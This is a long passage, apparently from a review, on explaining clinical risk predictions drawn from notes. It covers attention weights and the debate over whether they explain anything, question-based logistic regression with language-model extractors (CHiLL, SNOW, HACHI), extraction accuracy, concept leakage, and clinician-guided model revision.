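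Among patients whom the model wrongly flagged, the highest-ranked words included abbreviations for hepatitis C and tuberculosis. European guidelines recommend an HIV test for people with these conditions, so some of these apparent errors may be patients whom doctors should have tested. However, Morales-Sánchez and colleagues use deletion only to determine the sign of a word's score and take its size from attention, so a high-ranked word may have little effect on the prediction.

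For one MIMIC-III patient, *Multimodal Prompt Learning with Irregular EHRs for Robust Monitoring* (2026) removes each note in turn and shows both the direction and the size of the change in the predicted risk of death. Notes describing poor responsiveness and severely low blood sugar raised the predicted risk, while two others lowered it. This method needs one extra run of the model per note, which is practical for a few notes but slower for thousands of sentences.

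Some tasks only require finding the relevant text, so the weights do not need a sign. *Learning from Lost Provenance* (2026) uses data from a cancer registry that recorded a tumor group for each patient but not which reports supported it. The weights help select the reports about the tumor, which are then used to train another classifier.

### Is attention an explanation?

Models with attention had become common by the late 2010s, and many researchers presented the attention weights as explanations. Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this assumption in *Attention is not Explanation*. They argued that if the weights explain a prediction faithfully, they should agree with other measures of importance, and very different weights should lead to different predictions.

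Most of their experiments used weights on single words in a recurrent network, which processes a text in order and produces a vector for each word that also reflects the words around it. Two tasks used discharge summaries from MIMIC-III. In one, the model had to predict whether a summary had a diagnosis code for diabetes, and in the other, whether a patient's anemia was acute or chronic.

The weights agreed only moderately with the effect of deleting each word. On the two hospital tasks, Kendall's τ was between 0.38 and 0.44. Agreement with gradients was similar, at 0.38 to 0.47. It rose to between 0.68 and 0.81 in a simpler model that computed each word's vector separately, so mixing information across words probably caused much of the disagreement.

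Jain and Wallace then kept the vectors fixed and shuffled the weights. The prediction often barely changed, even when one word had originally received most of the weight. They also searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the predicted probability by no more than 0.01, and often found weights that were almost entirely different. In a negative film review, the emphasis shifted from "waste" to "was".

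The same is possible for the invented patient. Weights of 0.44 for the clear film, 0 for the ejection fraction and 0.56 for atrial fibrillation also produce a risk of 36%. A clinician who saw these weights would think the model had ignored the ejection fraction.

Patients with diabetes were an exception. Changing the weights for their summaries usually changed the prediction, probably because a few words, such as the name of the disease, were enough to determine it. This is reassuring for conditions that the notes name directly, but less so for a risk model that has to combine many weak signs.

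Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that Jain and Wallace had changed the weights by hand, separately for each text. A trained model computes its weights from the text, and nobody had shown that any model would produce the alternative weights. In the example above, the model gave the ejection fraction a weight of 0.3, and the zero was set by hand. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can provide *an* explanation without being the only one.

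To make the test fairer, they trained complete models to match the original predictions while producing different weights. The models did so, although their weights differed less from the originals than those Jain and Wallace had found. On the diabetes task, one such model had the same F1 score as the original, 0.775. The F1 score combines the share of flagged patients who have the condition with the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags. A perfect score is 1.

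Wiegreffe and Pinter next asked whether the original weights contained more useful information than the alternatives. They trained a simple network that processes each word separately and gave it different sets of weights. Its F1 scores on the hospital tasks were as follows.

| Weights given to the simple network | Diabetes | Anemia |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 |
| Learned by the simple network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 |
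| Taken from the original model | 0.753 | 0.931 |
| Taken from the model trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.932 |

For diabetes, the original weights helped far more than the alternatives, so they were not arbitrary. For anemia, the two sets worked equally well. Wiegreffe and Pinter suggest that a few words indicated anemia so strongly that it was hard to find alternative weights that didn't help.

They also propose a simple check that any hospital could run by retraining the model with equal weights. If the retrained model predicts just as well, the learned weights cannot explain much about the original model's performance. With equal weights, the F1 score fell from 0.775 to 0.706 for diabetes and from 0.938 to 0.899 for anemia, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 for sorting news articles.

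Wiegreffe and Pinter also retrained the diabetes model from different random starting points and found that the weights for patients without diabetes varied widely. They use this to argue that the alternative weights are less surprising than they seem. The variation should worry clinicians, because a routine retraining could change which sentences a display highlights even if the patient's record stays the same.

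The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter find the weak correlations with other measures convincing, and caution researchers who want one true, faithful account of a prediction. Their defense justifies using weights to suggest passages to read, but not telling a clinician that a highlighted finding raised the risk. *Attention is not Explanation* applies less directly to design B when the model processes sentences separately, because such a model resembles the simpler one whose weights agreed better with gradients. Either way, the weights have no sign, so they don't show whether a sentence raised or lowered the predicted risk.

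Later work gives little reason to rely on raw weights. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) describes experiments by Serrano and Smith in which the largest weights often failed to identify the vectors that mattered most to the prediction. The weights may also be implausible to human readers. In *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders*, Nguyen, Gravier and Sébillot (2025) found that attention only loosely matched the words that people highlighted when comparing two sentences. They mention an earlier medical study in which physicians found highlights based on word similarity more informative than attention. Gradient-weighted attention had good results on MIMIC-IV, which suggests that combining attention with gradients can make it more useful.

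### Testing the weights and training better ones

Recent work in pathology tries to make the weights more reliable. *ReaMIL* (2026) measures how few tiles the model needs to reach its prediction, because heavily weighted tiles can be redundant and may not be enough to reproduce it. With the same measurement for notes, a clinician could tell whether the three sentences on the screen account for the predicted risk or whether it depends on a hundred others.

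*Statistical Testing for Multiple Instance Learning via Selective Inference* (2026) tests whether a heavily weighted item differs from a typical reference item by more than chance would explain. An ordinary significance test would be misleading because the model selected the item for standing out. The method corrects for that selection, but a significant difference does not show whether the item raised or lowered the prediction.

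*CAR-MIL* (Chraki, Marza and colleagues, 2026) changes the training instead. Its model learns two sets of weights for the same vectors. The main set produces the prediction, while the second must stay close to the main set but lead to a different prediction. Comparing the two sets shows which items support the model's prediction and which count against it.

For the invented patient, the second set of weights might be 0.3 for the clear film, 0.45 for the ejection fraction and 0.25 for atrial fibrillation. The risk would rise from 36% to 64%. A clinician could see that the higher risk came from moving weight from the film to the heart findings, which a single set of weights would not show.

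Chraki and colleagues tested this on groups of handwritten digits, where they knew which images supported or opposed the correct answer. They scored each method out of 100 on how well it identified both kinds of evidence. Ordinary attention scored 61.5 on one task and 53.1 on another, while CAR-MIL scored 84.6 and 89.7. On real pathology slides, they removed tiles in order of importance, as ranked by each method. This steadily lowered CAR-MIL's confidence but sometimes raised confidence with ordinary attention. CAR-MIL classified the slides about as well as the other methods.

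A simpler method, running each image alone through the ordinary model, came close on the digit tasks, scoring 78.5 and 87.7 without any change to the training. For the invented patient, this would give risks of 3% for the clear film, 93% for the ejection fraction and 83% for atrial fibrillation, clearly showing whether each sentence points to higher or lower risk. The method ignores how sentences affect each other, and a model trained on full records may behave strangely when it receives a single sentence. Chraki and colleagues did not test either method on clinical notes, where a sentence's meaning often depends on its neighbors.

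## Logistic regression on features a language model reads from notes

Relevance weights belong to passages, and every patient's record contains different passages. Design C instead asks the same questions about every patient, so each question can have its own signed coefficient. McInerney, van de Meent and colleagues (2023), in *CHiLL*, set out the method in full. It has four steps:

1. An expert writes yes-or-no questions, such as "Does this patient have an enlarged heart?"
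2. A program splits the notes into chunks of up to 512 tokens and gives a language model each chunk with each question. The language model computes how likely "yes" and "no" are as its next word.
3. The probability of "yes", divided by the sum of the two, is the answer for that chunk. The highest answer among the chunks becomes the patient's inferred feature.
4. A logistic regression computes the risk from these features.

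As formulas, the feature for question n and the prediction are

fₙ = max over chunks of P(yes) / [P(yes) + P(no)]

log-odds = b + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + ... + w_N f_N

Only the constant b and the coefficients w are fitted to data from patients with known outcomes. The language model, or extractor, needs no further training. McInerney and colleagues used Flan-T5-XXL, an open model from 2022 that fits on a single graphics processor, so a hospital can run it without sending notes elsewhere.

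### The invented patient and a misread film

Suppose a pulmonary edema model asks three questions and b is −1.6.

| Question | Feature value | Coefficient | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the ejection fraction low? | 0.90 | 1.5 | +1.350 |
| Is there atrial fibrillation with a fast heart rate? | 0.95 | 0.5 | +0.475 |
| Are the lungs clear? | 0.70 | −0.8 | −0.560 |

The contributions add up to 1.265, and adding the constant gives log-odds of −0.335, or a risk of 42%. The constant alone corresponds to a risk of 17%, which is the risk for a patient whose three answers are all 0 rather than the unit's base rate of 20%.

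Suppose the extractor misreads the X-ray report and answers the last question with 0.1. The X-ray's contribution shrinks from −0.56 to −0.08, and the risk rises to 54%. The arithmetic is still exact and the coefficients still make medical sense, so a clinician can find the mistake only by comparing the feature value with the report.

Feature values are also easy to misunderstand. The 0.7 measures how strongly the extractor favors "yes" over "no" for one chunk of text. It equals the probability of clear lungs only if the extractor's confidence is well calibrated. A low value may mean that the notes rule out a finding or never mention it.

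Taking the highest answer also has drawbacks. If the admission film showed clear lungs and a later one shows fluid, the feature for clear lungs stays high. False findings also become more likely as records get longer. If the extractor wrongly gives a confident "yes" for 5% of chunks, and these errors are independent, a patient with four chunks has a 19% chance of a false finding, and a patient with 100 chunks has a 99% chance. McInerney and colleagues used at most four chunks per patient, or roughly 1,500 words, which is a small fraction of a typical emergency patient's chart.

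### How well inferred features predict

McInerney and colleagues tested the method on four tasks. Three used MIMIC-III notes to predict readmission within 30 days, death in hospital, and which of 28 disease categories applied to the patient. The questions for these tasks covered the ten most common diagnosis codes, and two custom questions covered whether the patient had a chronic illness and whether the condition was life-threatening. The fourth task was to assign 12 labels, such as edema or fracture, to chest X-ray reports, using 105 questions that a radiologist on the team wrote.

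The table gives the AUROCs. The word-count models are logistic regressions on how often each word appears, with extra weight for rare words.

| Model | Disease categories | Readmission | Death in hospital | X-ray labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClinicalBERT, fine-tuned | 0.820 | 0.661 | 0.874 | 0.991 |
| Counts of 30,000 words | 0.830 | 0.694 | 0.872 | 0.952 |
| Counts of 100 words | 0.697 | 0.613 | 0.787 | 0.881 |
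| Inferred features, graded | 0.719 | 0.626 | 0.806 | 0.889 |
| Inferred features, yes or no | 0.669 | 0.603 | 0.719 | 0.828 |
| Flan-T5 asked for the outcome directly | 0.711 | 0.579 | 0.816 | 0.800 |

ClinicalBERT and the large word-count model were more accurate than the inferred features on every task, by 0.04 to 0.11. Additive models usually lose much less accuracy than that on structured data. The large word-count model has 30,000 coefficients, too many to read in practice. When McInerney and colleagues limited it to 100 words, it did slightly worse than the inferred features on all four tasks, but the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

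The X-ray task probably makes the method look worse than it is. Its labels came from CheXpert, a program that extracts them from the report text, so the report often contains the answer in words that ClinicalBERT and the word-count model can use directly. The short list of questions also limited accuracy. Removing questions at random from the X-ray model lowered its performance in a way that suggests more questions would help, and the radiologist noticed many findings missing from the list while annotating 50 reports.

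Replacing the graded answers with a plain yes or no lowered AUROC by between 0.02 and 0.09. Answers of 0.55 and 0.95 both become "yes", so the logistic regression cannot give less weight to findings extracted with low confidence.

### Comparing the coefficients with a radiologist's judgment

The radiologist had also recorded which of the 105 questions should support each of the 12 labels. McInerney and colleagues ranked the questions by coefficient and calculated how often a question on the radiologist's list ranked above one not on it. This AUROC, calculated over questions instead of patients, averaged 0.67 and was 0.62 for edema. For five of the 12 labels, the question with the largest coefficient was on the radiologist's list.

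The worst result, 0.29 for lung opacity, may reflect the radiologist's list more than the model. The radiologist listed only two questions for that label, about blood and fluid in the air sacs, and put questions that mention opacities by name under other labels, such as edema and pneumonia. Many questions also overlap. "Enlarged heart?" and "increased cardiothoracic ratio?" are nearly the same question, so how the model divides weight between them means little, as with the counts of hospital visits in the readmission model. Even allowing for these problems, 0.67 is too low for a clinician to assume that any particular coefficient is sensible.

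In one case, the model predicted edema for an X-ray report that CheXpert had labeled as negative, and the radiologist checked the features to find out why. The features that contributed most were "alveolar filling process" and "alveolar fluid". Both described the report accurately and could support edema, though they more commonly indicate pneumonia or something else. The radiologist then read the report and concluded that the model was right and CheXpert had mislabeled the report.

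McInerney and colleagues chose this report because it looked like edema at first glance, so this example does not show how often such a review helps. Wrong labels are not rare, however. *Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels* (Yamagishi, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to relabel 24,434 chest CT reports from a public dataset. The new labels matched the existing ones 96.4% of the time. In a sample of 97 disagreements, radiologist review supported GPT-5.4's label in 72.

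A second case concerns atelectasis, the collapse of part of a lung. One cause is pneumothorax, in which air gets between the lung and the chest wall. On an X-ray, this can appear as a dark area at the top of the lung, called apical lucency. Apical lucency should therefore count in favor of atelectasis, but the model gave it a negative coefficient. McInerney and colleagues suspect that radiologists who find a pneumothorax, which can be dangerous, often do not look for or report the less important atelectasis. If so, the coefficient is accurate for radiologists' reports but misleading about whether patients have atelectasis, much like the asthma term in the pneumonia model.

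The coefficients can also be wrong when the predictions are right. In the X-ray model, consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or pus) had a negative coefficient for pneumonia, although it is a typical sign of the disease. In the example that McInerney and colleagues show, the extractor had detected the consolidation, but other features outweighed its coefficient. The model therefore still predicted pneumonia, and checking only the prediction would not have revealed the error.

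A strange coefficient may come from the extractor. In the readmission model, narrowed coronary arteries ranked among the strongest features when Flan-T5 supplied the answers, but not when the team fitted the model to the actual diagnosis codes. The team attributes the difference to misread notes. Because the coefficient applies to the extractor's answer, it may reveal little about the condition itself if the answers are poor.

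### What the answers hide

A clinician can follow how the regression calculates the risk from the answers, but not how the language model gets those answers from the notes, because the language model is a black box. McInerney and colleagues acknowledge that it is generally hard to verify that the model answers the question the expert had in mind. They recommend questions whose answers a person can check against the record, such as whether the heart is enlarged, but warn that clinicians may not take the time to check.

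The question "Is the patient at risk of death?" fails this test because the answer is a prediction. In a model that predicts death, the question also restates the outcome. The logistic regression might give the answer a large coefficient and predict well, but the clinician would learn only that the predicted risk is high because the language model predicted that the patient may die.

This may have happened to some extent in the mortality task. The two custom questions, one of which asked whether the condition was life-threatening, raised the AUROC from 0.752 to 0.806. Flan-T5 scored 0.816 when it answered the question about death directly.

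Graded answers can hide a similar problem. With only the ten diagnosis questions, yes-or-no answers predicted death about as well as the actual codes did, with AUROCs of 0.699 and 0.697. Graded answers to the same questions reached 0.752. They may have captured severity or doubt, which codes leave out. But the extractor may also have given answers closer to "yes" whenever a note described a very sick patient, whatever the question. Researchers call it concept leakage when a feature carries information about the outcome that does not belong to its stated meaning. This can happen even if the notes contain nothing from after the time of prediction.

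Narain, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) give examples from real records in *Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models*. A concept bottleneck model first predicts named concepts, then uses them to predict the outcome. Theirs uses a neural network where CHiLL uses logistic regression. They used it to identify acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), a severe form of lung failure, in 1,953 intensive care patients from MIMIC-IV. The model combined structured data with a language model's yes-or-no answers to questions about the notes, including whether the patient had ARDS.

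For one patient without ARDS, the language model answered "yes" to that question and caused a false alarm. For another, it reported a cardiac arrest that had not happened, and the logistic regression missed a case of ARDS. In both cases, correcting the one wrong answer fixed the prediction. Adding the language model's answers improved performance by 8 to 10%, but it is hard to know how much of that gain came from asking for the diagnosis itself.

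An advantage of this design is that answers can be corrected, but a changed prediction does not prove that the original answer was wrong. Narain and colleagues replaced three concepts with their true values in patients whom the model had misclassified. This corrected the predictions for 18 of 22 missed cases and 45 of 55 false alarms. Replacing the same number of concepts with median values from the training patients, which contain no information about the individual, still corrected 17 of the missed cases, but only 10 of the false alarms.

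Some models show scores for named concepts but do not use them to make predictions. *SHIFAMIND* (Sved and Lu, 2026) assigns diagnosis codes to discharge summaries and shows a score for each of 160 concepts, such as fever. A separate part of the network computes these scores, and the diagnoses do not depend on them. When Sved and Lu trained a version that predicted only from the scores, its average AUROC was 0.699, compared with 0.942 for the full model. An evaluator can check whether a model uses its displayed concepts by changing a score and seeing whether the prediction changes.

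### How accurately newer models read notes

Flan-T5 is now several generations old. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (Schwethelm, Kuntzer et al., 2026) used two small Gemini models, and fixed rules for simple sections, to turn 300,720 MIMIC-IV discharge summaries into tables. This cost about €1,900, or less than one cent per hospital stay. Three doctors compared samples of the output with the original text. Accuracy was 99.8% for allergies, 95.2% for medical history and physical examinations, and lowest for important test results, at 92.2%.

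The invented patient's chest film would fall into that last category, and the ejection fraction probably would too. If each answer has a 92% chance of being right and errors are independent, a model with three questions would get all three right for about 78% of patients. A model with 105 questions and 95% accuracy would make about five errors per patient. Many of these would be on questions with small coefficients, so which answers are wrong matters more than how many.

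Discharge summaries are also relatively tidy. Matheson, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance*, had Claude models answer 232 questions from a national heart registry using the unprocessed records of 25 patients. Trained abstractors, who fill in registry forms from patient records, answered the same questions and agreed with each other about 98% of the time. The models averaged 96% accuracy on questions about medications and events but only 62% on the four questions about timing. They were always right about diabetes and high blood pressure, but only 68% of the time about a previous heart attack.

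The models were told to decline when unsure, but they did so for only 1% of answers and often got the hardest questions wrong. Carta Healthcare conducted the study and employs the abstractors, and the sample was only 25 patients. Still, the weakness in timing matters for risk prediction, because a model that confuses yesterday's clear film with last month's will misjudge the invented patient even if it interprets every sentence correctly.

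Language models are more accurate on narrow questions about a single report. In *Who labels best?*, the best language models labeled 2,923 structured CT reports on blood clots in the lungs with an F1 score of 0.98, compared with 0.92 for eight radiologists and 0.81 for fixed rules. The best of 22 models in *Large Language Models for Accurate Medical Chart Abstraction* (2026) extracted details of stroke procedures about as accurately as junior medical students.

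The choice of model makes a large difference. *A Large Language Model Leaderboard for Clinical Note Entity Extraction* (Martin, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared open models with a manual review of hospital records in Calgary. The smallest, Llama 3.2 3B, found 97% of the conditions that the reviewers had recorded, but only 40% of its positive findings were correct. With such a model, CHiLL's rule of taking the highest answer would produce even more false positives.

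A hospital that upgrades the extractor would also need to refit the logistic regression and check its calibration again, because the coefficients were fitted to the old extractor's answers. If a newer model gave "Are the lungs clear?" a value of 0.98 instead of 0.7, the invented patient's risk would fall from 42% to 36%, although nothing about the patient had changed.

### Testing each feature before using it

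Chaiken, Khowal and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Extubation Failure Prediction with LLM-Derived Features from Respiratory Therapy Clinical Notes*, predicted which patients would die or need a breathing tube again within seven days of its removal. They used a small Llama model to extract 15 features from respiratory therapists' notes, such as the strength of a patient's cough and the amount of mucus. They checked the extractor before fitting the risk model.

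Two lung specialists reviewed the team's labels for 200 test notes. The extractor's F1 scores ranged from 0.52 for a spontaneous cough to 0.99 for thick mucus. Chaiken and colleagues dropped features that the extractor identified poorly or that largely duplicated others, which left nine. Such a check requires a few hundred labeled notes, far fewer than training a new extractor would, and shows which of the extractor's answers are reliable.

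The data came from 3,243 patients in Seattle, 20% of whom had the outcome. Adding the note features to structured data raised the AUROC of a logistic regression from 0.729 to 0.749. The gain is well within the margin of error, but it disappeared when the team shuffled the note features among patients, as it should if the notes supplied real information. With both models set to catch about 74% of failures, the one with note features would raise about five fewer false alarms per 100 patients. Logistic regression did better than gradient boosting, a more complex method, which had an AUROC of 0.671 with all the inputs.

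The coefficients for thick or plentiful mucus and a weak cough had the expected signs, but a diagnosis of acute respiratory failure was associated with a lower risk. Chaiken and colleagues suggest that doctors may not record this diagnosis when a patient also has a head injury or stroke. If so, this is another coefficient that reflects documentation habits.

A small coding decision in the study also hid information. The extractor could label a feature "not mentioned", but the risk model did not always keep that label separate. For the cuff leak test, in which therapists check whether air escapes around the breathing tube, both "absent" and "not mentioned" were coded as 0. Doctors regard an absent leak as a possible sign of a swollen airway, so the model received the same value for a warning sign as for a note that did not mention the test. Fewer than 5% of patients had any mention of the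 test, which limits the effect of this error.

### Leaving the questions to language models

Choosing the questions takes expert time. Clinicians can revise a draft list as a team, as in *Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models* (2026), or a hospital can automate the whole process. Wang, Vallon and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-Based Feature Generation from Clinical Notes for Outcome Prediction*, built an automated system called SNOW. It divides the work among several agents, each of which is a language model with its own instructions:

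- A discovery agent goes through the notes and proposes features that might predict the outcome.
- An extraction agent finds their values for each patient.
- A validation agent compares a sample of values with the notes. It can accept a feature, drop it, or send it back with new instructions.
- Other agents clean up the values and write code for combined features, such as an average over several regions of the prostate.

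A logistic regression then uses the features to predict risk. Wang and colleagues tested SNOW on 147 men treated for prostate cancer at Stanford, predicting whether the cancer would return within five years. Structured data alone gave an AUROC of 0.691. Adding SNOW's features raised it to 0.761, close to the 0.771 from features that specialists spent about a year defining and extracting by hand. They also tried 14 ways of turning the notes into word counts or vectors, and none improved on the structured data.

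In a fourth comparison, Wang and colleagues gave a language model detailed instructions for extracting the same features that the specialists had used, and the AUROC was 0.732. The manual version used the same definitions, so the difference of about 0.04 might come from misread notes.

All these comparisons are uncertain, because only 11 of the 147 men had a recurrence. Wang and colleagues repeated their analysis with 50 different splits of the data, but the splits reuse the same 11 men. With so few recurrences, an AUROC of 0.76 has a margin of error of about 0.17 in either direction, according to a standard formula. SNOW could therefore be as good as the specialists or considerably worse.

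Automation also makes the hidden parts of design C harder to check. Language models propose the questions, extract the answers from the notes and check those answers, so a shared error could pass through every stage. The discovery agent is also given the outcome that the model will predict, and could propose a question that restates it. A specialist can still read SNOW's list of named features and compare a sample of the values with the notes.

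## Clinicians revising question-based models for head injury and kidney injury

Clinicians can also take part during the search for questions. In *Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models*, Feng, Kothari and colleagues present HACHI, in which an AI agent (a language model that can run statistical software) looks for yes-or-no questions and fits a small logistic regression to the answers. A clinical team studies the result, changes the agent's instructions or the data, and starts another search. HACHI went through two trials at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), and the record of each round includes the mistakes.

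### The search and the review screen

The team first decides how many questions the model may have. The search then has six steps:

1. The language model reduces each patient's notes to key phrases of up to three words, with synonyms and broader terms.
2. A logistic regression finds the phrases most strongly associated with the outcome. The language model uses these phrases and its own medical knowledge to write a first set of questions.
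3. The language model answers every question for every patient, and the agent fits the risk model to the answers.
4. The agent sets one question aside and looks for phrases that predict the remaining error, which is the outcome (1 or 0) minus the predicted probability. The language model turns these phrases into candidate questions.
5. The agent tries each candidate in the empty place. The best one replaces the old question if it gives a higher AUROC on patients held back from the fitting.
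6. The agent moves to the next question and repeats steps 4 and 5.

Ten repetitions are enough to challenge every question at least once. Because the agent changes one question at a time, it can miss a pair of questions that work well only together. Chance also affects the result, so the team runs several searches in parallel and compares the lists.

The review screen shows the questions in the model, the language model's answers for each patient, the patients with wrong predictions, and the model's performance on test patients. Wrong predictions come first so that a clinician with little time sees the most likely problems. The team then meets, and the data scientists turn its comments into new prompts, data filters or code. Sivaraman, Vossler and colleagues (2026), some of whom also co-wrote the HACHI study, point out in *More Than "Means to an End"* that reviewers can change the general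 instructions but cannot directly edit a question.

Each round took one to two hours of review. UCSF's *How New AI Framework Can Help Doctors Build Better Tools* (2026) reports a total of under eight hours, compared with a process that often takes months. The comparison favors the framework because the hours cover only reviewing results and giving feedback, not assembling the notes or changing the code.

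### Head injury in children

A CT scan can find a brain injury, but its radiation slightly raises a child's risk of cancer, so doctors want to scan only the children who need it. A pediatric emergency doctor, a clinical data analyst and three data scientists tried to predict which children would be diagnosed with traumatic brain injury. They sampled 400 children with the diagnosis and 400 without it from the Oakland and Mission Bay campuses of one children's hospital, covering 2014 to 2024. To keep scan results out of the input, they used only the history and examination section of doctors' notes, and only triage and nursing notes timestamped before the scan.

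| Round | Questions, with coefficients | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Loss of consciousness (2.70), brain bleed (1.74), neurological event (1.58), note mentions a coma score (1.23), seizure-free (1.10) | 0.92, or 0.88 on cleaned data |
| 2 | Loss of consciousness (3.46), normal coma score and age 2 or over (1.50), convulsions (1.04), altered mental status (0.82), intact cranial nerves (−0.65) | 0.90 |
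| 3 | Loss of consciousness (4.34), history of mild brain injury (1.41), swelling at the back of the head (1.21), vision changes (1.07), intact memory (−0.53) | 0.90 |
| 4 | Loss of consciousness (1.58), altered mental status (0.73), headache (0.25), normal gait (−0.22), head trauma (0.08) | 0.91 |

The high AUROC in the first round surprised the team. "Brain bleed" was a possible explanation, because doctors usually learn of a bleed from the scan that the model is meant to help them decide whether to order. The team found two sources of leakage. Half of the affected patients had come from another emergency department with a diagnosis or scan results. In other cases, notes timestamped before the scan order mentioned scan results. Removing these patients left 304 cases, and the first model's AUROC fell to 0.88.

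The first model also included a question about whether the note mentioned a score on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which grades how alert a patient is. The answer shows whether staff recorded a score but not how alert the child was. For the second round, the team required questions to begin "Does the note mention the patient having...".

The second model gave children aged two or over with a normal coma score 4.5 times the odds of brain injury (e^1.50), although a normal score should be reassuring. The team responded with a sign rule, which allowed a question into the model only if its coefficient had the sign that the language model predicted on medical grounds.

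In the third round the sign of every coefficient made sense, but the AUROC was 0.93 at Oakland and only 0.71 at Mission Bay. Oakland supplied three patients for every one from Mission Bay. It is also a trauma referral center that receives more severely injured children, and loss of consciousness distinguished the injured children well there but not at Mission Bay. In the last round, the team weighted the patients so that both campuses counted equally. The AUROC rose to 0.86 at Mission Bay and stayed at 0.93 at Oakland. The January preprint of *Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models* gave 0.80 for Mission Bay with the same questions and coefficients, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

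The final model is easy to read. A child who lost consciousness and has an altered mental status scores 1.58 + 0.73 = 2.31 higher on the log-odds scale than an otherwise similar child with neither, which means about ten times the odds. However, one of the model's five questions, "head trauma", adds little, because the answer is yes for 95% of the children and a yes raises the odds by only 8%.

### Kidney injury after surgery

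The second team, which included an anesthesiologist, predicted which adults would develop acute kidney injury within seven days of general surgery. It sampled 800 patients who developed the injury and 800 who did not, from 2016 to March 2024, and used the notes anesthesiologists wrote before the operation. A patient counted as a case if creatinine, a waste product the kidneys remove from the blood, rose by 0.3 mg/dL or to 1.5 times its earlier level. This definition is broad, and 74% of the cases were in the mildest of three stages.

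The first ten-question model had an AUROC of 0.60. Its questions covered conditions such as diabetes, swelling and a fast heart rate, because the default instructions mentioned only patient characteristics. The team knew that the type of operation often matters more, so they added surgery to the instructions, and the AUROC rose to 0.70. In the revised model, the coefficient was 1.03 for exploratory laparotomy, in which surgeons open the abdomen to look for a problem, and −1.01 for minimally invasive surgery.

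For the third round, the team asked for precise definitions. "High-risk surgery" became "major or high-risk surgery", with examples such as a major abdominal operation or an expected blood loss of more than 500 mL. The AUROC rose to 0.73. The anesthesiologist had also suggested looking at patients' medications, but the final model had no question specifically about them.

The team then assembled a separate test set from April to December 2024.

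| Round | AUROC, original period | AUROC, later period |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Patient characteristics | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| 2. Surgical factors added | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| 3. Precise definitions added | 0.73 | 0.76 |

Surgical factors clearly helped in both periods. Feng and colleagues suggest that precise definitions improved the predictions by making the language model's answers more consistent, but the results from the later period don't support this. A better argument for precise definitions is that they make two clinicians more likely to agree when answering the same question about a patient.

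The test on the later period is also the most convincing in either study, because the review screen shows test results after each round, and a team that keeps revising after seeing them can end up tailoring its choices to the test patients. The head injury model was not tested on a later period.

### Which faults did the readable model expose?

| Fault | What exposed it | Could the team have found it with a black box? |
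|---|---|---|
| Notes contained scan results | The wording of a question | Probably, from influential words or from the timing of the notes |
| The model used the mention of a coma score | The wording of a question | Possibly, but a highlighted word would not separate the mention from the score |
| A normal coma score raised the risk | The sign of a coefficient | Only with a signed explanation and a close look at the text |
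| Poor performance at Mission Bay | AUROC calculated for each campus | Yes, in the same way |
| No surgical factors | The list of questions | The fault might not have arisen |

Only one of these faults was discovered through the sign of a coefficient. "Brain bleed" had a positive coefficient, as a doctor would expect, and the team became suspicious because it knew when doctors learn of a bleed. Attributions can prompt the same suspicion, as when SHAP showed that a discharge model relied on the word "discharge". But a leak is harder to overlook in a list of five questions, and because the search favors the strongest predictors, a serious leak is likely to be on the list. A weak leak may not be, so a sensible list does not prove that the data are free of leaks.

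Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that the team might have found the leak earlier if everyone on it had been able to see the timing of the notes during data extraction. Because that check comes before any model is fitted, it works equally well for a black box.

Ordinary subgroup testing revealed the gap between the campuses. Sivaraman and colleagues argue that no purely automated system would have chosen to weight the campuses equally. That choice is a value judgment, but a program can calculate the AUROC for each campus without a clinician asking for it. The readable model was more useful for explaining the gap than for finding it, because the team could see that loss of consciousness dominated and then check how well it predicted the outcome at each campus. The coefficient for loss of consciousness, 4.34, multiplies the odds by 77, which might have prompted that check sooner.

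The missing surgical factors are a different kind of fault, because here the clinicians were correcting a weakness of the question-based design. HACHI left out the type of operation because its instructions restricted the questions. A model that processed all the words in the notes could have used that information from the start.

Feng and colleagues conclude that a fully automated process would have missed the leakage, the reliance on writing style and the difference between campuses. This is plausible, but neither case study includes a comparison with the agent running for the same number of rounds without clinicians. The preprint reports that more search steps within a round brought no significant improvement, so longer searching alone probably does not explain the gains. A language model using the team's own checklist of common faults might have found some of these problems, but nobody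 has reported trying this.

### Does the sign rule fix the data or hide the problem?

Requiring coefficients to have the expected signs makes sense because clinicians are unlikely to trust a model that treats a normal finding as dangerous, and a coefficient can have the wrong sign just because two questions overlap or the sample is small. The AUROC also stayed at 0.90 under the rule.

But an unexpected sign is also evidence about the data, and the positive coefficient for a normal coma score probably had the same cause as the fault in the first round. If most children in the sample had normal scores, asking whether the note mentions a normal score would be nearly the same as asking whether it mentions a score at all. Staff may record the score more carefully when a child's condition worries them. In that case, the model would still have depended on documentation after the rewording, and the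 sign rule would have hidden this by removing the positive coefficient.

The first head injury model contained a similar clue. Being seizure-free had a coefficient of 1.10, which raised the predicted risk for children whose notes ruled out seizures. Doctors may be more likely to write "no seizures" about a child with a serious blow to the head. In the first kidney model, a low hematocrit (a low share of red cells in the blood) had a coefficient of −1.01, although doctors usually consider anemia a risk factor for kidney injury. The published feedback on that round doesn't mention the hematocrit question, which was no longer in the model by the next round.

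Suppose doctors in the invented patient's unit order a chest film mainly when they suspect pulmonary edema. Patients whose notes mention clear lungs would then be at higher risk than patients without a film, and "Are the lungs clear?" might have a coefficient of +0.3. The sign rule would reject the question, so the model would lose a useful finding, and nobody would learn that its apparent effect depended on who had a film. It would be better to ask separately whether the patient had a film and what it showed. The coma score could likewise have three answers: normal, abnormal and not recorded.

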